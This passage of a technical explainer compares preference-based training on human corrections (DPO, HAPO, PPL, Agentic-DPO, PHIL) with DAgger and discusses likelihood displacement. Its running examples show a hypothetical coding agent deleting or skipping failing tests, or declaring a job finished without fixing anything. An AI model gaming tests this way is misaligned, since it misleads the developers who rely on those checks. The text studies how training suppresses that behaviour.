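So a policy and its reference together imply a reward. The other ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers a⁺ to a⁻ with probability σ( r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Substituting the implied rewards cancels Z(s), which nobody could compute for a language model. It cancels because both actions belong to the same state. What remains is the loss that Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, adapt from language models to control tasks:

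loss = −ln σ(βm)

m = ln( π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s) ) − ln( π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s) )

The margin m is how much further apart the two log probabilities are than under the reference. It starts at zero, where the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

### What a pairwise step changes

With a softmax, ln π(a⁺ | s) − ln π(a⁻ | s) is just the difference between the two scores, because the sum over all actions appears in both terms and cancels. A gradient step of size η therefore gives

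Δz₊ = ηβ σ(−βm)

Δz₋ = −ηβ σ(−βm)

and leaves every other score alone. At the start σ(0) is one half, so with η = β = 1 the correction's score rises by 0.5 and the rejected action's score falls by 0.5. Here is that step for the agent that deletes a failing test 70% of the time, beside the DAgger step from before.

| Action | Before | After DAgger step | After DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
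| Delete | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Skip | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

DAgger does better here. Its push on deletion is the probability of deletion, 0.7, while DPO's is 0.5 whatever that probability is.

The comparison reverses for rare actions. Suppose there are only two actions and the agent deletes 1% of the time. DAgger's push against deletion starts at 0.01 per step and shrinks as deletion becomes less likely, so it needs about 450 steps to bring the rate to 0.1% and another 4,500 to reach 0.01%. DPO's push starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, so it reaches 0.1% in 5 steps and 0.01% in about 45 more. A smaller β weakens each step but delays the shrinking. With β = 0.1, DPO reaches 0.1% after about 25 steps and 0.01% after about 50.

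The strongest argument for using a negative signal on corrections is that it can further suppress unwanted actions that are already rare, which imitation does worst. This requires a recorded pair containing the rare action, which the developer can reuse at every step. If the software instead samples a new rejected action from the learner each time, the average push against the rare action shrinks with its probability, as it does in on-policy distillation.

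### The shared feature cancels

Imitation raised the probability of deletion in the two-feature example, where repair and deletion both change a file and the agent mostly reads. The features were (1, 1) for repair, (1, 0) for deletion and (0, 0) for reading. DPO follows the difference between the features of the two actions in the pair:

(1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1)

Repair and deletion share the feature "changes a file", so it cancels. A step with η = β = 1 adds 0.5 to the weight on "changes the faulty function" and leaves the other weight unchanged. The score for repair rises by 0.5, and the scores for deletion and reading stay the same.

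| Step taken | Read | Repair | Delete | Repairs per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| Imitation | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.142 | 2.5 |
| Pairwise | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.094 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.116 | 4.1 |

The pairwise step avoids the increase in deletion but barely suppresses it. Deletion's score does not change, and its probability falls from 0.100 to 0.094 because repair gains a little probability from every other action. Halving the probability of deletion takes 12 such steps.

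Most practical methods add an imitation term to the preference loss, and the last row shows one combined step of equal size. The ratio of repairs to deletions is higher than after either step alone, but deletion is still more likely than before training. The preference loss falls anyway because it depends only on the ratio. A second combined step lowers the probability of deletion to 0.085, compared with 0.127 under imitation alone, so the negative signal shortens the rise in deletion but doesn't prevent it.

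### Labels without pairs

On a robot, the robot's action and the person's correction often don't share a state. By the time a person takes over, the arm has already moved, and nobody can return it to the exact position where it went wrong. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore doesn't use pairs. Its method, HAPO, marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all others, including the robot's other actions, as desirable.

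HAPO's loss comes from Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a 2024 method that needs only a good or bad label for each action. Write r for ln( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ), and z₀ for the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference. The loss is

−λ_D σ(r − z₀) for a desirable action

−λ_U σ(z₀ − r) for an undesirable one

The loss falls as the policy makes an undesirable action less likely than it was under the reference policy, after adjusting for how far the policy has drifted from the reference overall. This penalizes the action on its own, without comparing it to a preferred action.

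In the two-feature example, penalising deletion without pairing it with repair suppresses repair too. At the start, with λ_U = 1 and a step of size 1, the penalty alone reduces deletion from 0.100 to 0.085, a larger drop than the DPO step produced. But repair also falls, from 0.100 to 0.087, because the penalty lands on the feature the two actions share, and the agent reads more. If "repair" were also marked as desirable in the same state, with equal weight, the updates to the shared feature would cancel and the result would be exactly half a DPO step. HAPO's good and bad labels mostly come from different states, so nothing ensures that they cancel. Xia and colleagues have a similar problem with the gripper, which is usually open or closed for good reason in the ten actions before a takeover, so they leave it out of the penalty.

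HAPO extends KTO by weighting each sample. The learner, a pretrained model called OpenVLA, turns camera images and an instruction into discrete tokens that stand for movements. Because a token's probability is a poor measure of how far the arm will be from the right place, HAPO uses the distance between the recorded movement and the one the policy would make now. A desirable action gets more weight when the policy is far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight when the policy is still close to it.

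Xia and colleagues collected 50 rollouts with takeovers on each of four simulated assembly and stacking tasks, and tested each policy in 50 trials per task.

| Method | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Base policy, before corrections | 40.5% |
| "Dagger" | 39.0% |
| DPO with artificial rejected actions | 37.0% |
| KTO | 43.5% |
| HAPO | 48.0% |

The nine-point lead over DAgger is weaker evidence for a negative signal than it appears, because the baseline isn't standard DAgger. It clones a mixture of expert demonstrations and whole interaction rollouts, and Xia and colleagues mention no step that removes the robot's failed actions from those rollouts. If those actions stay in, the baseline trains the robot to repeat its mistakes, which HG-DAgger never does. Lauffer and colleagues found that imitating the learner's turns cancelled nearly all the benefit of their corrections.

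HAPO and KTO also use a reference policy to limit how far training can move the policy, while the cloning baseline has no such limit. The effect showed when Xia and colleagues trained on scenes with moved or recoloured objects and then retested the original tasks. The "Dagger" policy dropped from 39.3% to 30.7%, KTO stayed at 39.3%, and HAPO rose to 45.3%. HAPO's advantage probably comes partly from forgetting less.

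The same pattern held on a real robot arm that places a square piece over a peg, with 20 trials per condition. HAPO succeeded 85% of the time, against 65% for both the base policy and "Dagger". With the peg in new positions, HAPO succeeded 55% of the time, the base policy 25% and "Dagger" 10%.

For the weakest result in the table, the rejected actions were the policy's own predictions with random noise added, so they weren't mistakes the robot makes. Training against them lowered success below the base policy's.

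### Copying a pair to predicted states

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), by Cai and colleagues, gets more training data from each correction. The software shows the person where the robot will be over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its current action. If the person sees a crash coming and takes over, the software records the person's action a_h and the robot's proposed action a_n. It adds the pair "a_h over a_n" to the dataset for each of the next few predicted states, and also trains the robot to imitate a_h in the real state.

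Copying the pair supplies labels for the dangerous states that an early takeover avoids, on the assumption that the correction still applies a few steps later. Cai and colleagues bound the gap between the person's performance and the robot's by an expression of order

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how far the copied pairs are from what the person would really have chosen, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the dataset are from those the robot visits. Copying further ahead reduces δ_dist and increases δ_pref. In simulated driving, success peaked when they copied each pair to four predicted states.

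The loss is DPO's without the reference policy, plus log loss on the person's actions:

−ln σ( β ln π(a⁺ | s) − β ln π(a⁻ | s) ) − ln π(a_h | s)

In simulated traffic, PPL reached 76% success after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. Proxy Value Propagation reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps, and Intervention Weighted Regression reached 23% with 5,200. The comparison doesn't include HG-DAgger.

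A set of ablations, with a trained program standing in for the person, separates the parts.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| PPL | 81% |
| Imitation of the person's actions in real states only | 42% |
| Imitation of the preferred action in the copied pairs | 36% |
| Random action in place of the rejected one | 38% |
| Random action in place of the preferred one | 45% |
| Preference loss only, no imitation | 4% |

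Removing the rejected action from the copied pairs lowers performance by 45 points, and replacing it with a random one lowers it by almost as much. The learner's actual mistake therefore provides information that the correction alone does not. This may be partly because a copied correction is often slightly wrong. A driver who steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle will need a different angle four steps later, so imitating "10 degrees left" there teaches an error. The pair only teaches the learner to prefer 10 degrees left to driving on into the obstacle, which is more likely to be correct.

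The last row shows that the preference loss nearly always failed without imitation, even though the stand-in expert supplied three times as much data. Cai and colleagues explain that imitation keeps the policy close to the demonstrations.

Copying has no obvious counterpart for a coding agent, since "restore the test" is pointless after the test is back.

### Sampling the learner's likely mistakes

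The agent doesn't have to make a mistake for the developer to find out what it would be. Agentic-DPO, from Chen and Yuille, takes recordings of an expert and asks the learner what it would do in each state:

1. Clone the expert first, and freeze a copy as the reference.
2. In each of the expert's states, draw four actions from the current learner without executing them.
3. Discard any that are malformed or amount to the expert's own action, such as the same tool with the same arguments.
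4. Pair the expert's action with the most likely action that is left. If none is left, skip the state.
5. Train on the DPO loss plus half the log loss on the expert's action, then draw new mistakes. Repeat for five rounds.

If the engineer's recording contains a failing test that the agent would delete, "delete the test" becomes the rejected action in the preference pair, and the test stays in place. Each training step with this method took 1.6 times as long as a step of plain cloning, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that needs fresh rollouts.

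Agentic-DPO keeps the expert's states and changes the loss, whereas DAgger changes the states and keeps a positive-only loss. The Agentic-DPO agent is therefore never trained on a repository with a test missing, and Chen and Yuille acknowledge that the method can't discover states that only the learner reaches. They partly compensate by inserting an invented error and its correction into the history before some of the expert's actions. The method also treats any action that differs from the expert's as wrong, so it penalises a second good repair.

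The Agentic-DPO paper tests three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on benchmarks for calling tools, serving customers of a simulated shop and using websites. Its abstract reports that the 9-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% with plain cloning and 41.4% with Agentic-DPO on the shop tasks. But Agentic-DPO also rewrites each example in several formats, so cloning with the same rewriting is the fairer baseline. The rewriting is meant to keep the model from confusing differences in format with differences in decision.

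| Average over the benchmarks | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 40.7 | 46.2 | 55.0 |
| Cloning with rewritten formats | 57.2 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| Agentic-DPO | 66.0 | 68.4 | 73.0 |

By this measure, the rounds of preference training add 8 to 11 points. Some of that gain may come from the additional imitation of the expert in those rounds rather than from the rejected actions. The ablations don't test the rounds with imitation alone, but they do test them without it. On the tool benchmark, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% after preference training without the imitation term, well below the 83.4% for cloning with rewritten formats. With both terms, it scored 90.9%.

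Given the settings, a large effect from the rejected actions is somewhat surprising. Chen and Yuille use β = 0.008, so a pair lowers the rejected action's score by at most 0.004 for a step of size 1. The imitation term lowers it by half the action's probability. The pair therefore has the larger effect only on actions with a probability below about 0.8%, and four draws would include a given action that rare at most about 3% of the time. The method is best at correcting mistakes the learner makes often, and imitation already lowers the scores of those actions strongly.

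### Recording what the learner would have done

PHIL, the robot system of Jiang and colleagues, gets real preference pairs from takeovers. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned path in the room, and takes control when the plan looks wrong. During the takeover, the policy keeps running and produces a plan for the next 1.5 seconds every half second. The software records these plans but doesn't execute them. Each plan becomes a rejected action, and the robot's actual movement from the same position becomes the preferred one. The software doesn't count the last plan as rejected, because the operator hands back control when the displayed plan looks acceptable.

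This solves two problems with takeovers. The learner's action and the correction share a state, and the operator steps in before the mistake is carried out, so the pair includes the mistake. A coding agent could do the same by showing each command before running it. If the agent proposed deleting a test, the engineer would block the command and undo the edit instead, giving a pair for the exact state in which the agent proposed the deletion.

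PHIL's policies include diffusion models, whose action probabilities are hard to compute, so the loss compares imitation losses instead:

loss = imitation loss on the original demonstrations − λ ln σ( β [ ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺) ] )

where ℓ is the policy's usual imitation loss for a stretch of movement. When ℓ is the log loss, the bracket is ln π(A⁺ | s) − ln π(A⁻ | s), the same quantity as in PPL.

In the main tests on a real robot arm, PHIL had a mean success rate of 70.3% against HG-DAgger's 44.0% with a diffusion policy on four tasks, and 76.9% against 57.8% with the pretrained model X-VLA on three. Both comparisons change two things at once, because PHIL learned from early takeovers made with the headset, while HG-DAgger learned from ordinary takeovers made without it.

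Jiang and colleagues also ran a test that separates them, using the diffusion policy with few demonstrations. They collected five rollouts with early takeovers and five with ordinary takeovers, then made a mixed set from two of the early-takeover rollouts and three of the others. They trained each method on each of the three sets, with 25 trials per task.

| Training | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
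|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger, early takeovers | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| PHIL, early takeovers | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| HG-DAgger, ordinary takeovers | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| PHIL, ordinary takeovers | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| HG-DAgger, mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| PHIL, mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

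The two rows for early takeovers are the cleanest available test of whether rejected actions help, because PHIL and HG-DAgger had identical corrections and the same original demonstrations, and only PHIL used the rejected plans. PHIL succeeded in 54 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger in 40, a difference of about two standard errors. Nearly all of the difference came from the towel and carrot tasks. The methods also differ slightly in another way, since HG-DAgger imitates the corrections, whereas PHIL uses them only as the preferred half of a pair. The result therefore shows the effect of replacing imitation of the corrections with preference training, not of adding preference training to imitation.

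With ordinary takeovers, PHIL did worse than HG-DAgger. The operator had no headset in these rollouts and never saw the plans that PHIL treats as rejected, so some of them may have been fine. With mixed data, PHIL did worse than the untrained base policy on three of the four tasks, while HG-DAgger had its best results. Jiang and colleagues don't explain PHIL's drop in performance. Unseen plans alone don't account for it, because PHIL did better when all five rollouts were ordinary takeovers.

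When each method gets the data that suits it, PHIL averages 54% and HG-DAgger 52%, a difference of two trials in 100. A developer who already has a mixture of corrections would do far better with plain imitation. The pairwise loss helped only when the rejected actions were ones a person had looked at and turned down.

### Task success and the unwanted action itself

A higher success rate is weak evidence that training suppressed unwanted actions. In the two-feature example, one combined step raised the probability of repair from 0.10 to 0.47, so the agent would fix many more bugs, but it also made the agent more likely to delete a test. HAPO, PPL, Agentic-DPO and PHIL were all judged mainly by completed tasks, and none of the experiments above reports the probability of the rejected actions before and after training.

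Jiang and colleagues directly counted one unwanted action, the unnecessary recovery movement. With HG-DAgger, switching from ordinary to early takeovers cut the count from 214 to 21 in 120 successful rollouts. HG-DAgger's loss contains no rejected actions, so the drop doesn't depend on a negative signal.

Verma and colleagues provide better evidence for the negative signal. They measured the cost of unsafe behaviour separately from the task reward. They started with policies that performed well but broke safety limits, and used 100 safe and 20 unsafe rollouts per task. In each state of a safe rollout, the recorded action is preferred over an action sampled from the current policy. In unsafe rollouts, the sampled action is preferred over the recorded one. The loss combines the DPO loss with a term for imitating the safe actions. The baseline is behaviour cloning on the safe rollouts alone.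 Costs below 1 are within the safety limit.

| Average cost | Five running, hopping and swimming robots | Seven other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Cloning of safe rollouts | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| PREFINE | 0.2 | 0.5 |

On the five robots, cloning safe behaviour left the cost at four times the limit, while training with preferences reduced it almost to zero and earned a higher reward. On the other seven tasks, cloning alone had already achieved most of the reduction in cost. The data were whole rollouts sorted by cost rather than expert corrections, and nobody checked whether each sampled action was worse than the recorded one. Still, the results show that a pairwise loss can suppress behaviour that remains after training on positive examples.

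When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term, the cost fell further, but the reward collapsed within 10,000 training steps, so part of the gain in safety came from the policy no longer doing the task.

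## Where pairwise training on corrections fails

A preference loss falls whenever the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions widens, even if both actions become less likely. The pairs may also describe mistakes the learner no longer makes, or mark a good action as rejected.

### When both actions become less likely

In *likelihood displacement*, preference training lowers the preferred action's probability, and the lost probability goes to actions outside the pair. This can happen when actions share features, but not when training can adjust each action's score separately, because a DPO step then raises the preferred action's score and lowers only the rejected one's.

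Suppose a test fails, and the coding agent can finish anyway, repair the function or delete the test file. Its network has only one feature for these actions, the amount of code they change, which is 0 for finishing, 1 for repair and 2 for deletion. The engineer prefers repair to deletion. DPO updates the network in the direction of the difference between their features, 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent learns to favor smaller changes. Because finishing changes no code, the agent also becomes more likely to finish while the test still fails.

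| DPO steps (η = β = 1) | Finish | Repair | Delete | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.097 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

The agent now declares the job finished without fixing anything 94% of the time, even though the loss indicates that training went well and deletion has nearly disappeared.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out when this happens. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of ln π for the preferred and rejected responses. In a small DPO step, the preferred response loses probability if

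‖g₊‖² < g₊ · g₋

In the example, each gradient is the action's feature minus the average feature, which starts at 0.7. So g₊ is 0.3 and g₋ is 1.3. The condition holds because g₊² = 0.09 is less than g₊g₋ = 0.39. In general, it holds only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer.

This fits earlier work, reported in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), that links displacement to pairs whose two responses are similar by the model's own measures. Corrections can easily produce such pairs, for example when the engineer changes one line of the agent's patch. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO step on a single pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response. By the same mechanism, lowering the probability of a rejected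 response could also lower the probability of a preferred response that resembles it.

Jian and colleagues also state that the preferred response never loses more probability than the rejected one. The example contradicts this, since repair loses more than deletion in every step after the first. A small DPO step guarantees only that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's grows.

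They argue that the lost probability goes mainly to the response that was already most likely. To test this, they sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. They used five correct answers as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, and left out the model's most likely answer. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also made the omitted answer more likely.

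Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the changes on a larger dataset. They trained Pythia-410M, another small language model, on HH-RLHF, the collection of rated conversations that Hong and colleagues used. The last column shows results for their own method, which weakens the push against a rejected response once that response is improbable.

| Change in log probability | DPO | Gated DPO |
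|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses | −11.90 | +1.17 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 | −7.31 |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 | −1.42 |

DPO reduced the likelihood of unrelated responses about as much as that of rejected ones, while the model's most likely outputs gained 5.85. So the large drop for rejected responses is poor evidence that the model learned to avoid them in particular.

Displacement doesn't always occur. On the same conversations, the preferred responses lost 6.24 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 0.06 with a Llama model of the same size. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, they gained 1.13 with the same Llama model.

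Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that a model can minimise DPO's loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred response's probability. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, both probabilities fell. Ordinary training involves far less repetition, but Jian and colleagues found damage under less extreme conditions. Their small Qwen model solved 44.3% of school mathematics problems after supervised fine-tuning and 35.4% after they added DPO. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 0.9 points.

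### What an imitation term costs

The usual remedy is to keep the log loss on the preferred action. In the one-feature example, an equally weighted log loss pushes the weight up while DPO pushes it down. The two balance when the probability of repair is 0.27, so repair no longer collapses, but the probability of deletion is 0.14 instead of 0.004. A network with another feature that distinguishes repair could reduce both losses, so the trade-off should usually be milder.

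DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred action has become less likely than under the reference policy:

loss = −ln σ( β [ m − λ max(0, ln( π_ref(a⁺ | s) / π(a⁺ | s) )) ] )

With λ above about 3.3, this method has no lasting effect on the three probabilities in the example, because any change that makes deletion less likely also makes repair less likely, and the penalty reverses that change.

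Cho and colleagues found something similar in a small test with four possible responses per prompt. For one prompt, DPO-Positive left the preferred response's probability almost unchanged, and it failed to suppress some responses outside the pairs. With their language model, it worked as intended, making the preferred responses more probable and the rejected ones less so.

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, chose DPO-Positive for a Polish language model after also trying DPO, ORPO and three other methods. They mainly wanted to improve the style of its answers, so their choice is little evidence about suppressing harmful actions. They set λ to 2.5 and β to 0.05, but their formula doesn't multiply the λ term by β, so their λ is equivalent to 50 in the formula above.

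ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, combines imitation and preference in one loss and needs no reference policy:

loss = −ln P(a⁺ | s) − λ ln σ( ln( odds(a⁺ | s) / odds(a⁻ | s) ) )

P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and the odds are P / (1 − P). Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with three values of λ.

| λ | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
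|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More likely | No less likely |
| 0.5 | More likely | Less likely |
| 1.0 | Less likely | Less likely |

The smallest weight gave no suppression, and the largest caused displacement even with the imitation term at full strength. So an imitation term helps only if it is weighted correctly relative to the preference term. Hong and colleagues also found that λ = 1.0 gave worse answers than 0.1 on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better answers on open-ended questions. A coding agent's work is probably closer to the first group of tasks.

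Adding a log loss to DPO can make imitation too strong. Cho and colleagues report that at common settings (β = 0.1 and a log-loss weight of 1), the log loss pushes the model toward the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Their model moved far from its reference policy as a result.

Two other remedies, Mouiche and Bahi's gate and Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO, limit how strongly training pushes down the rejected action's probability. Bounded-DPO replaces the learner's probability for that action with a mixture of the learner's and the reference policy's. With an even mixture and β = 0.1, an action that has fallen to 1% of its reference probability is pushed down only about 1% as strongly as under DPO.

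Both therefore weaken the negative signal for rare unwanted actions, where that signal has its greatest advantage over imitation. The weakened signal may still suppress these actions enough. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the log probability of the rejected responses fell by 7.31, which made them about 1,500 times less likely. But a developer who wants to eliminate a rare, irreversible command should check its probability directly.

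Benchmark scores hardly help in choosing between these remedies. On an instruction-following test, Cho and colleagues' four main methods scored within two points of one another at each of two model sizes, and each method was run only once.

### Old pairs and new mistakes

Pairs collected once describe the mistakes the policy was making at the time. Before training, for example, the agent deletes a failing test 70% of the time, repairs the function 20% of the time and skips the test 10% of the time. The engineer provides one pair, which prefers "repair" to "delete". If training can adjust each action's score separately, then after 100 DPO steps with η = β = 1 the agent repairs the function 95% of the time, skips the test 3.4% of the time and deletes it 1.7% of the time.

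Skipping is now twice as common as deletion, but no pair includes it. Further training on the old pair does little, because the size of its gradient on each score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005. If the engineer labels new rollouts, the data can include skipping as a rejected action.

The states the agent visits also change. An agent that no longer deletes tests gets further into its tasks and may encounter a failing style check for the first time. The first round of pairs contains no such state, so the agent faces covariate shift again.

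Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argued in 2024 that preference training should use a model's own imperfect outputs. According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), later studies found that taking new responses from partly trained models, labelling them and training on them largely improved performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version, online DPO:

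1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss, then sample again.

Cai and colleagues' test with random rejected actions compares real mistakes with invented ones. The question remains open because they didn't compare new mistakes with old ones.

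There is little reason to expect fresh pairs alone to prevent displacement in DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with new pairs before each of 240 updates. The gradients from the preferred and rejected responses went through much the same transition as they did with fixed pairs.

Most of this evidence comes from language models answering fixed prompts, where collecting new pairs adds new responses but no new prompts. An agent's actions affect which states it reaches, so new pairs would also cover new states, and collecting them could help more than these experiments suggest.

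Someone has to judge the new pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online methods need frequent judgements during training, which can be expensive. As a compromise, it describes generating a batch from the current policy before each training run and mixing it with older data. DAgger already does this in its rounds.

If a developer reuses old pairs and makes the current learner the new reference policy after each round, the margin m of every old pair goes back to zero. These pairs then push at full strength again, including against actions the learner has almost stopped taking. Mouiche and Bahi attribute the damage from DPO to this kind of push. Keeping the original reference policy avoids the reset.

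### Good actions marked as bad

A takeover doesn't show which action was at fault, so some methods mark a fixed number of actions before it as bad. HAPO marks the ten actions before the takeover.

Suppose the coding agent's first edit fails in 30 of 100 rollouts, and each time it correctly rereads the error message. In 10 of these rollouts it then repairs the function. In the other 20 it deletes the test, and the engineer takes over. A rule that marks the last two actions before each takeover as bad gives rereading 20 bad labels and 10 good ones. With equal weights, training makes the agent less likely to reread the error message after a failed edit, when it most needs to.

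Rereading is still better than deleting the test immediately, which would lead to a takeover every time. Unlike a fixed window, RLIF's learned values can reflect this difference. Shortening the window to one action would solve this case, but if the engineer took over one turn late, the window would miss the deletion.

More data doesn't correct these labels, because the same good action gets the blame each time. Random errors are less serious. If a share q of the pairs for two actions in a state have their labels swapped, the loss is lowest when

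βm = ln( (1 − q) / q )

With 10% of labels swapped and β = 0.1, the best margin is about 22, which still allows very strong suppression.

The engineer can remedy this directly by marking the action she objects to, either in the log or when the agent proposes it. That would also avoid PHIL's problem with rejected plans that the operator had never seen.

Correctly rejecting an action in one state can make the agent less likely to take it in a similar state where it is right. Suppose that when a test is obsolete, an agent correctly deletes it 60% of the time, "repairs" working code 30% of the time and skips the test 10% of the time. The agent then trains for 100 steps on the pair "repair" over "delete" from states where the test is still needed. If a fifth of each change in score carries over to states where the test is obsolete, the agent deletes only 37% of obsolete tests and changes working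 code in 53% of these cases.

No pair counteracts this, because the engineer agrees when the agent deletes an obsolete test and so makes no correction. DAgger's ordinary labels do include that state, with deletion as the right action, which is a reason to keep them alongside the pairs.

The expert's answer may also be no better than the learner's. *InCo-DPO* (2025) tested a rule that always prefers a stronger model's response and rejects the learner's. It did worse than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from either model. *InCo-DPO* suggests the rule wrongly rejected some of the learner's better responses. But the experimenters had already removed pairs in which the learner's response scored higher, so this explanation is doubtful.

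Ociepa and colleagues had larger models score every response in Bielik's preference data from 0 to 10. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, swapped the labels if the rejected response scored higher, and had people review the remaining pairs. An engineer could more simply record whether she rejects the agent's action or merely prefers her own.

### Adding pairs to DAgger's loop

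These results suggest a way to add pairs while keeping DAgger's loop:

1. **Clone the expert's demonstrations.** This is DAgger's usual first round, and the results for Warm-STAGGER support it.
2. **Let the learner act, and record each action it proposes.** DAgger's theory and experiments support training on the states it reaches. Holding risky commands for approval is an inference from PHIL's early takeovers on robots.
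3. **Have the expert label every state, and mark the actions she rejects.** The labels are standard DAgger. The separate mark is an inference from the problems with fixed windows and unseen plans.
4. **Make a pair only when she rejects the learner's action and gives a better one for the same state.** DPO's derivation requires the same state. Leaving out actions she merely wouldn't have chosen is an inference.
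5. **Train on all the labels with log loss, and add a preference loss on the pairs.** Cai and colleagues' ablations support combining the two. No source gives a weight that works everywhere, and Hong and colleagues' results show that the choice matters.
6. **On held-out corrections, track the probabilities of the preferred action, the rejected action and everything else.** The displacement studies show why the margin isn't enough. Lowering the preference weight when the preferred action becomes less likely is an inference.
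7. **Run the new policy, count its unwanted actions and collect new corrections.** DAgger's guarantee depends on repeated rounds, and the work on online DPO favours new pairs. Keeping old labels for imitation follows DAgger, but how long to keep old pairs is an open question.

None of the experiments described here tests the whole procedure. Cai and colleagues' Predictive Preference Learning comes closest, because it combines imitation with pairs collected from new takeovers as the learner improves. But it copies each pair to predicted states and doesn't label every state the learner visits.
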